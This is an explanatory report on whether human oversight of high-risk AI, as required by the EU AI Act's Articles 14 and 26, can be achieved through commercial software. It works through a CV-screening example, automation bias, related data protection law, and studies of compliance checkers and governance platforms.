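# Can meaningful human oversight of AI be bought as off-the-shelf software?

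## Human oversight and the products sold to support it

Human oversight of AI means monitoring an AI system in use and being able to disregard, correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires it for high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring, and systems in certain regulated products. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for the products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

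The duty concerns what people understand about a system, what they notice, and what they have the power to change. Organisations are preparing for it partly by buying software, including AI governance platforms. In February, *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), by the research firm Gartner, named regulation as the main driver of spending on these platforms and forecast that it would reach $492 million in 2026. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast $275 million for 2026, up 77% on the year before, and $462 million for 2027. It gave no reason for the lower 2026 figure, so the direction of the market is clearer than its size. Some vendors explicitly tie their products to the oversight duty. *AI Human Oversight*, a page by the workplace software company WalkMe, presents oversight as a "workflow control" and lists capabilities that it links directly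 to Article 14.

It is hard to say whether buying such a product delivers the oversight the law requires, partly because nobody has settled what would count as enough. The technical standards meant to spell out the Act's requirements are late, as EU lawmakers acknowledged in the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the gap this leaves. An auditor can quickly confirm that a system has a stop button, but finding out whether the person beside it would press it at the right moment takes an experiment, with staff, realistic cases and someone competent to interpret the results. Software is far better suited to the first kind of check than the second.

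### Who oversees what

The Act splits responsibility between providers and deployers, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. A bank that commissions a credit-scoring tool and runs it under the bank's name is both provider and deployer. The reviewer is the person the deployer assigns to oversee the system's outputs, usually an employee who also has other duties.

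Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that when a system works well nearly all the time, shifting attention to other tasks is a rational response. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. Reviewers can therefore become less watchful as a system becomes more accurate.

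The weakest form of oversight is nominal review, which exists on paper but has little chance of changing a wrong output. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives an example from ride-hailing in which an algorithm sets drivers' pay and human oversight exists formally, but appeals rarely change the outcome.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that polices how EU institutions handle personal data, defines both "meaningful" and "effective" oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Meaningful oversight is active involvement that improves decisions, and effective oversight is involvement with a tangible good effect on outcomes, above all by preventing harm. Sterz and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms. The difference matters little here, because a reviewer who never changes anything that needs changing fails by either definition.

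### A worked example: screening job applications

Suppose an employer (the deployer) buys a CV-screening system from a software company (the provider). The employer receives 10,000 applications a year, and the system recommends rejecting 8,000 of them. Of those rejections, 400 (5%) are wrong, meaning that a careful reading of the CV against the job criteria would have kept the applicant in. A recruiter on the employer's staff (the reviewer) reviews the recommendations and can reverse any of them. The figures are illustrative, but this type of system is common. The European Commission classes such ranking tools as high-risk even where recruiters can override them, because the scores remain a primary input to the decision.

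The recruiter must find 400 errors among 8,000 recommendations without overturning too many of the 7,600 correct ones. A recruiter who accepts every rejection without reading it is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. A dashboard that shows only how often the recruiter and the system agree makes this look like a good system with a competent person watching it.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a design fault and should not be in production. By that standard, an employer should arguably fix or drop a tool that wrongly rejects 400 people a year before asking anyone to supervise it. The checklist doesn't define "frequent", however, and a tool that errs in one case in twenty may still make fewer errors than the recruiters it replaced. Oversight is for the errors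 that remain after the provider has done what it reasonably can to prevent them.

### Before the decision, on an alert, or afterwards

A reviewer can step in at three points, and the choice among them limits what even a perfect reviewer could achieve.

When a recruiter reviews decisions before they take effect, no rejection goes out until the recruiter has accepted it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this arrangement a gate, where the process produces no decision without the human act. They contrast it with a switch, where the process runs by itself and a person can interrupt it. The usual scales of automation treat "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes" as neighbouring steps. But they give the recruiter very different jobs, because a rejection the recruiter ignores is held under the first and goes out under the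 second.

A gate shows the recruiter all 400 wrong rejections while they can still be reversed. The EDPS regards this window, before an output takes effect, as the one where oversight can matter most. But a gate guarantees only that somebody clicks. Baum and Laux argue that a person who must approve every output, and does so without judgment, is part of the decision process, not its overseer. They use "human oversight" more narrowly than in ordinary usage, reserving it for the corrective role of someone who watches the process from outside and can step in. They accept that one person may hold both roles, but worry that a recruiter whose main job is to keep applications moving is poorly placed to keep a critical distance from the tool.

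In intervention triggered by an alert, the system handles most cases alone and passes some to a person. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that stops when an applicant's income records conflict with the declared income, and hands the case to an official. This saves a lot of labour, but it depends on the system identifying doubtful cases. The EDPS also warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still continue unless someone has built in an explicit handover. Suppose the CV screener flags 1,000 of its 8,000 rejections as uncertain, and these include 150 of the 400 errors. A recruiter who made no mistakes would correct those 150, but the other 250 applicants would be rejected without human review.

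Review afterwards uses logs, samples or complaints. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a case in which tutors read transcripts of students' chats with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers. The researchers expect such work to spread, because it can keep up with systems that do more on their own. Its weakness is that the output has already had its effect. If the employer's recruiter checks a random tenth of the year's rejections (the EDPS checklist mentions 10% as a possible sampling rate for decision logs), the 800 cases will contain about 40 errors. Finding them may help those 40 people if the vacancies are still open. It helps next year's applicants more, if someone traces the pattern and has the system changed.

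The first of these timings differs from the last in whether a correction can still change the decision. Baum and Laux therefore classify holding a batch of outputs overnight for sign-off as real-time oversight with a delay. An employer can also combine timings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three layers: people who correct single outputs, people who watch the system's aggregate behaviour and can have it retrained or redesigned, and people who enforce legal and contractual obligations. People in the second layer could notice, for instance, that the screener rejects applicants with career breaks at an unusual rate, which a recruiter reading one CV at a time might never see.

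### Four conditions of effective oversight

Timing determines whether a reviewer has the opportunity to correct an error, but whether they do so also depends on other factors. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person who does this reliably needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A person is effective in oversight if and only if they have all four, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another.

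Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. How much a reviewer needs varies. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough for staff to be able to overwrite its recommendation and report the problem to the provider. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or input that the workplace ignores by default. According to the EDPS, Poland's employment service came close to giving its advisers a pseudo-option between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. In the hiring example, the "reverse" button gives the recruiter causal power only if the applicant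 then gets real consideration.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The recruiter has to know what the job requires, roughly how the screener works and where it tends to fail, and what happens after a reversal. Sterz and colleagues add that a reviewer may need to understand the system's input as well as its output, a point Article 14 does not mention. If the software misread a CV and dropped a degree, the score and its explanation will still look coherent, and only someone with the original CV open can see the mistake.

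Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose among the available actions and carry the choice through. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. If overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, the oversight fails even with an excellent control panel. The EDPS cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American accident investigators faulted both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to make sure she was watching the road. A recruiter reading the two-hundredth CV of the day risks the same lapse, with less dramatic consequences.

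The last condition, fitting intentions, is that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. An extreme violation would be a racist overseer of an admissions system who overrides high rankings of applicants of colour. Role conflict is a more everyday violation. An HR manager whose job is to invite only the strongest candidates may resist correcting an unfair rejection if that means inviting someone who looks weaker on paper. Employers can create such conflicts by what they reward. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare data to issue debt notices from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally required to validate the notices, but performance targets favoured volume and many employees passed them on without proper review. The EDPS also reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals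 in human resources and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Of the four conditions, good intentions look the hardest to supply through a product. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but argues that a motivating and satisfying interface could make good intentions more likely. That is plausible for a bored recruiter but much less so for one whose bonus depends on speed. Sterz and colleagues find almost no direct counterpart to this condition in Article 14, so the law offers little help either.

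An obvious weakness of their test, which they admit, is its vagueness. How much causal power is "sufficient" and which intentions are "fitting" depend on the context, and effectiveness comes in degrees. They defend the vagueness as necessary because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different things, but it means two honest assessors could disagree about the same recruiter. Gaube and colleagues instead judge effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The two approaches are compatible. Counting how many of the 400 wrong rejections the recruiter reverses would show whether oversight is working, and the four conditions help to explain why it is or isn't.

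### What vendors sell

The products fall into a few families, though vendors often bundle them:

- Governance platforms register an organisation's AI systems, map them to legal duties and collect compliance documents.
- Compliance checkers tell users which AI Act duties apply to their system, usually from a questionnaire.
- Approval gates hold an AI output or action until a person accepts it.
- Monitoring, explanation and logging tools track a system's behaviour and raise alerts, indicate why it produced an output, and keep a record of what it and its reviewers did.

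In the hiring example, only the last two families affect the recruiter's daily work. The first two mainly serve the employer's legal and compliance staff, who could have every document in order even if the recruiter clicks through rejections without reading them.

Gaube and colleagues divide an oversight arrangement into a task, the people who do it, the organisation around them and the technology that supports them. They mark the technology as optional, which understates its role where volumes are high. Nobody can sensibly check 8,000 recommendations a year without a decent interface, and Article 14 calls for "appropriate human-machine interface tools".

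Gartner offers a broader argument for buying. In its 2025 survey of 360 organisations, those that had deployed governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to be highly effective at AI governance as those that had not. This is weak evidence about oversight, because the organisations that buy platforms are probably the ones that already take governance seriously. "AI governance" also covers the management of all of an organisation's AI, and a recruiter's ability to spot a wrongly rejected applicant is a very small part of that.

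## What the law requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between two articles. Article 14 governs how providers design a high-risk system, and Article 26 governs how deployers use it, including whom they assign to watch it. In the hiring example, the employer therefore relies on design work that the software company finished before the sale, and the company relies on a recruiter it may never meet to oversee the system.

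### What the provider must build

The first paragraph of Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. "Natural persons" means human beings, as opposed to companies. A second AI model that checks the screener's rejections may help the recruiter, but under this wording it cannot replace the recruiter.

Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These risks may come from the system's intended use or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as an employer using a screener built for sales jobs to fill nursing posts. Oversight matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

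Paragraph 3 is the most directly relevant to what an employer can buy. It requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some measures into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies others before the sale for the deployer to carry out. For example, a screener that holds each rejection until the recruiter has opened the CV contains a built-in measure, while an instruction that a trained recruiter should re-read a sample of rejections every week is a measure for the deployer. The Act allows "either one or both" types, so a provider could in principle meet this paragraph largely through instructions, leaving the buyer's staff to do the oversight work they describe.

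Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the European Commission's text there are five abilities, given here with what each might mean for the recruiter:

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The recruiter would know, for example, that the screener handles foreign qualifications badly.
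- Remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives recommendations for human decisions.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 might mean a 62% match with the job criteria or a rank among this week's applicants, and the recruiter has to know which.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a screener, a safe state is presumably one in which no rejections go out and applications wait for someone to read them.

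The last two abilities depend mostly on controls and permissions. The others depend on what the reviewer understands, and the provider can only supply material to help, such as documentation, warnings and a clear display. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" also lets providers argue that a low-stakes tool needs less of all this.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The protection this gives depends on how independent the two checks are. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 9% of false matches, but that share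 could stay close to 30% if the same high confidence score sways them both. A recital in the Act's preamble suggests that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically, but such a record would not show whether the checks were independent.

The two-person rule also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because authorities in those fields have obvious uses for the technology. Article 26 retains a weaker safeguard for searches of recorded footage, under which police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

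### What the deployer must staff

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article sets no minimum hours of training and no maximum caseload. "Necessary" most naturally means necessary for the effective oversight that Article 14 describes. An employer that gives the recruiter a two-hour course on the screener but forbids reversals without a director's signature has withheld authority, even though it has provided training.

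The original AI Act required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reduced this to taking measures that support the development of AI literacy, because lawmakers thought the stricter version was a burden on smaller firms. Article 26 still requires that people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary training.

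Article 26 also requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to the provider's instructions, and to monitor its operation on the same basis. If the screener's instructions require recruiters to open every rejected CV, an employer that sets a pace at which nobody could do so is arguably in breach, whatever the quality of its decisions. If the instructions contain few requirements, deployers have a lighter duty, although they must still appoint suitable people. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so a provider can specify the checking but has little say over who does it or how their working day is organised.

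Deployers also have duties beyond individual cases. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. They must tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. For banks and other financial institutions, following the governance rules of financial services law counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty, but they must still assign competent reviewers.

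A deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot, never intended for recruitment, to rank job applicants would probably fall into this last group. It would then have to satisfy Article 14 as well as Article 26, and no supplier would have designed the oversight for it.

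### A result, or only the means?

Under the law's operative wording, compliance appears to depend mostly on what a company supplied rather than on what its reviewers achieved.

| Provision | Who must act | Key wording | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | Provider | "can be effectively overseen" | A system that makes effective oversight possible |
| Article 14(2) | Provider, through design | "shall aim to prevent or minimise" | Oversight directed at reducing risk |
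| Article 14(4) | Provider | "are enabled" | Abilities within the reviewer's reach |
| Article 14(5) | Provider, through measures the deployer applies | "ensure" | Two confirmations before action on a biometric match |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | "shall assign" | Suitable people in the role, with support |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | "shall monitor" | Continuing attention, and suspension if there is a risk |

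None of these rules requires anyone to catch a given share of errors. Even the biometric rule, which has the strongest wording, ensures only that two people confirm a match, not that they are right.

In their legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) nevertheless argue for a stricter reading. Article 14 expressly requires oversight to be effective. In their view, this makes effectiveness the legal standard, and the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures achieved their goal. They therefore reject the argument a provider might make that it only had to enable awareness of automation bias (over-reliance on AI) and is not responsible for whether reviewers are actually aware of it.

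Their argument is persuasive up to a point. "Can be effectively overseen" is a claim about a system, and evidence can disprove it. Suppose ten trained recruiters, with enough time and full authority, each review the 8,000 rejections in the hiring example, and none finds more than 20 of the 400 errors. It would be hard to argue that people can effectively oversee this screener, however complete its documentation. Now suppose nine of them find about 300 errors and the tenth finds none. The system evidently can be overseen, so the tenth recruiter and the employer who appointed them come under scrutiny instead. In both cases, the results matter as evidence of whether the provider and deployer supplied adequate means of oversight, though a single missed error would be weak evidence against either.

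This reading seems to fit the text best, though courts have not tested it yet. Under it, a list of product features is not enough to establish that a system complies.

### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14's most unusual requirement is the duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other. They found little explanation for it in the legislative history. The European Parliament had warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final Act's recitals omit that warning.

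They object first to where the duty falls. Article 14 places it on providers because the Act grew out of product safety law, which regulates whoever makes the product. But the bias arises at the deployer's workplace. Research links it to interface design and the presentation of information, which the provider controls, and also to fatigue, workload, training, accountability and the social environment, which are mostly outside the provider's control. The screener's developer can add a warning about over-reliance, but it cannot stop the employer from giving a tired recruiter 200 CVs to review.

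Laux and Ruschemeier try to close the gap by reading Article 26 together with Article 14. On this reading, the "competence, training and support" a deployer must provide include whatever is needed to make reviewers aware of the bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. They claim only that this reading is possible and plausible. It would matter a good deal in practice, because they see a considerable risk that providers will treat their own duty as mere notification, which a paragraph in the user manual would satisfy.

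Enforcement is also difficult because awareness is an internal state, and one bad decision rarely shows that automation bias caused it. A recruiter who accepts the system's wrong rejection may have read the CV carefully and misjudged it. Establishing bias usually requires examining many decisions, and preferably running an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-creating an oversight process for a court case would usually take too much time and money. They think expert testimony would be more practical, with psychologists examining the information reviewers received or checking time stamps for signs of inattention.

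An expert would also need to know what the right decision was, and that can be contested. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues, in which a provider declares that its hiring tool will select candidates from every group at a rate at least 80% of that of the most successful group. From ten women and ten men, the tool picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's own test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer might reasonably judge the process fair. EU discrimination law has no fixed numerical threshold to settle the matter. If the reviewer lets the result stand, an outsider can't easily tell whether the reviewer exercised judgement or relied too much on the tool.

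These obstacles matter most when an authority tries to prove the bias itself. Poor working conditions are easier to prove. If the employer's records show that the recruiter had twenty seconds per CV and no power to reverse a rejection, an authority could argue that the recruiter lacked support and authority without having to show what the recruiter was thinking. The explicit duty on deployers may therefore be more useful against over-reliance than the clause that mentions over-reliance by name.

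Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that measures against over-reliance can go too far. Because the Act names only the bias towards acceptance, providers have a reason to nudge reviewers towards distrust, for instance by having the system express doubts about its own output. Reviewers might then reverse correct outputs. In hiring this wastes interview time, and elsewhere it could violate the rights of the people concerned. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may be deliberately more tolerant of such mistakes in order to keep decisions in human hands. They would prefer the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, cover all relevant biases, and bind deployers as well as providers. They concede that testing every oversight arrangement might be the gold standard but would be too costly for lawmakers to demand everywhere.

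### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

Article 14 speaks of effective oversight. The phrase "meaningful human involvement" comes from data protection law, where it does a different job.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", the article may not apply if a person takes part in the decision. This gives organisations an incentive to involve a person.

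Europe's data protection authorities say in their joint guidelines on automated decisions that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. The oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", and the person carrying it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A recruiter who sees only the screening tool's score and an "accept" button would not be considering all the relevant data, even with full power to reverse the decision.

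The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21), about a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA supplied the score and a bank decided on the loan, so a human seemed to make the final decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that the test is whether the automated step was decisive, even if the person responsible had formal and substantive power to decide otherwise.

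They conclude that complying with the AI Act does not rule out a breach of the GDPR. Even if an employer has a well-designed screener and a trained recruiter who is aware of automation bias, its rejections might still count as solely automated if the score settles nearly all of them. A joint opinion that the EU's data protection bodies issued in 2021, before SCHUFA, was more hopeful, suggesting that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the Article 22 right. The reach of the SCHUFA judgment is uncertain because it concerned two separate companies and does not specify how much reliance on a score is too much.

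The United Kingdom has since put the word "meaningful" into statute. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. It also loosens the general restriction on automated decisions, permitting many of them if people receive safeguards such as the chance to contest the outcome.

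California's privacy regulations on automated decisions are more exact. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and human involvement takes a tool out of their scope only if it meets three conditions. The person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Two of these conditions closely resemble abilities in Article 14. The requirement to review and analyse is stricter in one respect, because the person must actually do it, so a recruiter who could have opened the CV but never did would fail.

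A vendor that advertises "meaningful human review" may mean any of these tests, but an approval gate that records a click is not enough to meet any of them.

### Adding a reviewer does not change the risk class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify systems for the uses listed in the AI Act by their intended purpose, so a tool can be high-risk even if it only advises a human. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight cannot also exempt a system from the category. Some companies may hope otherwise because, under the data protection rules, genuine human involvement can take a decision outside the strictest provisions.

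A narrow exemption covers systems that fall within a listed use but pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work for an assessment or improve work a person has already completed. The kind and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that its system qualifies, but adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough on its own. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt. A tool that sorts CVs by file format might qualify, while one that scores applicants would not.

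Providers decide for themselves whether they meet the exemption, without an authority's prior approval. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap here. A system that a provider describes as mere support may still steer the person it supports through automation bias, which Article 14 warns about. But Article 14 no longer applies once the provider has concluded that the system is not high-risk. They propose requiring providers to check the Act's safeguards against automation bias before claiming the exemption.

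According to a non-binding draft from the European Commission, a provider that excludes high-risk uses in its terms of service still has a high-risk system if its marketing or examples promote such uses. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Dates, fines and missing guidance

The high-risk rules were originally to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. Shortly before the first date, an amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and was to enter into force three days later, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The stated reasons include the late technical standards and delays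 in setting up national authorities. The European Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to the wording of Article 14.

The postponement may last much longer for some systems. The European Parliament and Council kept a rule that the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the software company launches its screener in early 2027 and never significantly changes the design, it and the employer may never owe the oversight duties for that system. Few vendors leave AI products unchanged for long, so the exemption will probably cover fewer systems as they release new versions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, and the GDPR applies throughout.

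The amendment also removes machinery, such as factory robots, from the list of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those rules will therefore set the oversight duties for manufacturers of AI-controlled robots, but the details are still to come.

Under the penalty rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a provider or deployer that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps" that the amendment added, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €3 million if it counts as a small mid-cap and up to €15 million if it does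 not. Each member state decides how far fines apply to its public authorities, so a welfare office that neglects oversight may face a smaller fine than a bank, or none.

When setting a fine, authorities must consider the circumstances, including whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. An employer that bought suitable oversight software and used it properly could cite this in mitigation, even if its reviewers had failed. Supplying incorrect or misleading information in reply to an authority's request is a separate offence, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, so an employer would be unwise to present a log of clicks as proof of careful review.

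Companies preparing for these duties still lack detailed official guidance on them. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and the European Commission said then that guidelines on the requirements would follow. Under the July amendment, the Commission must cover Article 26 as well as Article 14, and member states must take the guidelines into account in their rules on penalties. The European Parliament and Council set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product safety law, but the amended clause on Articles 14 and 26 contains no date.

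Technical standards have not filled the gap. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any oversight arrangement could pass as compliant, while small firms in particular are left unsure of their legal position. Some national authorities have issued guidance, including AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, which has its own guideline on Article 14. But only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it is unlikely to hear a case about the new oversight duties until some time after they begin to apply.

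## What oversight and compliance software can and cannot do

Organisations that lack official guidance on the oversight duties can use software that interprets the law. Other products change how reviewers work. Vendors' documentation is good evidence of what these products do, but weak evidence that they improve oversight.

### Compliance checkers

Users of a compliance checker typically answer questions about their AI system's purpose, the countries involved and any sensitive functions, such as facial recognition. The checker then assigns a risk class and produces a report on the duties that follow from it. One free checker, run by a non-profit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, as Tao, Kahraman and colleagues report in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026).

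They found 45 checkers and selected 12 that were publicly available, reasonably popular and up to date with the final text of the Act. Six, including one run by the European Commission, are branching questionnaires, where each answer determines the next question. The others are two fixed questionnaires, two chatbots, and two technical tools that analyse a model's test results or documentation.

Tao and colleagues then wrote six scenarios: emotion recognition at work (which the Act prohibits), CV screening (high-risk), a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose AI model offered to developers, a spam filter, and a model for research only. They ran all six through the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. They also examined which of 18 articles of the Act each of the 12 checkers covered.

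Ten checkers cover the rules on prohibited practices and on which systems count as high-risk. Only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems. Five cover Article 14 on human oversight, and five cover the deployer's duties in Article 26, but they are mostly not the same five:

| Type of checker | Number studied | Cover Article 14 | Cover Article 26 | Cover both |
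|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Technical tool | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An employer that relied on any checker except the two chatbots would therefore have missed at least one half of the oversight duty. The chatbots' answers could change, however. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. That user was right, but a mistaken user might also have changed its answer.

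Tao and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the gap. A few questions are often enough to establish that a CV screener is high-risk, but finding out whether people oversee it effectively takes evidence about the system's design and the employer's working practices, which a short questionnaire can't collect. None of the 12 checkers visibly tested whether users' answers were complete or consistent. An employer could say in good faith that it has human oversight even if its recruiter approves rejections without reading them.

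The reports are also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedge, a word such as "may" that makes a statement uncertain or conditional. CV screening had the lowest average of the six scenarios, at 49%, but individual checkers ranged from 20% to 80% for that scenario. These figures need some caution because legal duties often depend on facts the checker lacks. One checker's reports also averaged about three sentences, so a single "may" could move its score by about 33 percentage points. The better criticism is that the reports often fail to distinguish a missing fact, which the user could supply, from a qualification in the law itself.

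Users also learn more about what they must achieve than about how to achieve it. Of 220 sentences containing words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction that a user could follow, and most of those stated a legal duty. That is reasonable for a tool offered only to classify risk, but telling an employer to ensure human oversight doesn't help them decide how many CVs a recruiter can review in a day. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that identify the user's role, although providers and deployers have different oversight duties.

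Tao and colleagues warn that relying on current checkers may create a "false sense of compliance". This is a prediction, because they did not observe what users believed or did after reading a report. Their study covered only free checkers, so it provides little evidence about paid platforms. They collected one report for each combination of checker and scenario, and did not try to establish a definitive legal answer for comparison. They advise treating checkers as a first orientation and not as evidence of compliance. That seems right, and a first orientation is useful to a small company that has never heard of Article 14.

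### Governance platforms

Paid governance platforms handle more of the administrative work. In *PASTA* (2026), Yang, Kim and Yoon surveyed ten commercial platforms and found four common components. All ten have a registry, which lists an organisation's AI systems with details such as their purpose, owner and data sources. Nine assess risk, eight test models automatically for problems such as unfairness or inaccuracy, and seven assess compliance with particular laws or standards. None of the four components measures how many wrong outputs human reviewers catch.

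Some platforms assess compliance by having users complete a separate questionnaire for each law, which again leaves the answers unverified. Others scan code or collect technical data automatically. These methods are more objective, but they work only once the system exists, and although a scan can find an override function, it can't show whether anyone dares to use it.

In IBM's watsonx.governance, users create a "use case" for each business problem they want AI to solve. IBM's *Setting up an AI use case* explains that workflows and questionnaires then take the use case through risk assessment and approval. If the use case is a CV screener, a manager approves the plan to use it, but the 8,000 rejections it might later recommend do not go through this process. Administrators can also create placeholder slots for approval documents in IBM's inventory, which users fill by uploading files. A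 filled slot shows that a file exists, but someone still has to read the file to judge whether the oversight it describes is any good.

Microsoft's Purview Compliance Manager has a template for the AI Act that turns legal requirements, including human oversight, into tasks that an organisation can assign, track and support with evidence. Microsoft's *Establish AI Compliance Documentation* rates the effect on users as low, because administrators and compliance teams do the work and "end users are not affected". The recruiter's daily work therefore stays the same. The enterprise software company Ardoq likewise has its customers document the processes and staff responsible for oversight, but customers have to provide both themselves.

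This record-keeping is still useful. An employer can't oversee a screener that one department bought without telling anyone, and a registry with a named owner makes responsibility less likely to lapse when that person leaves.

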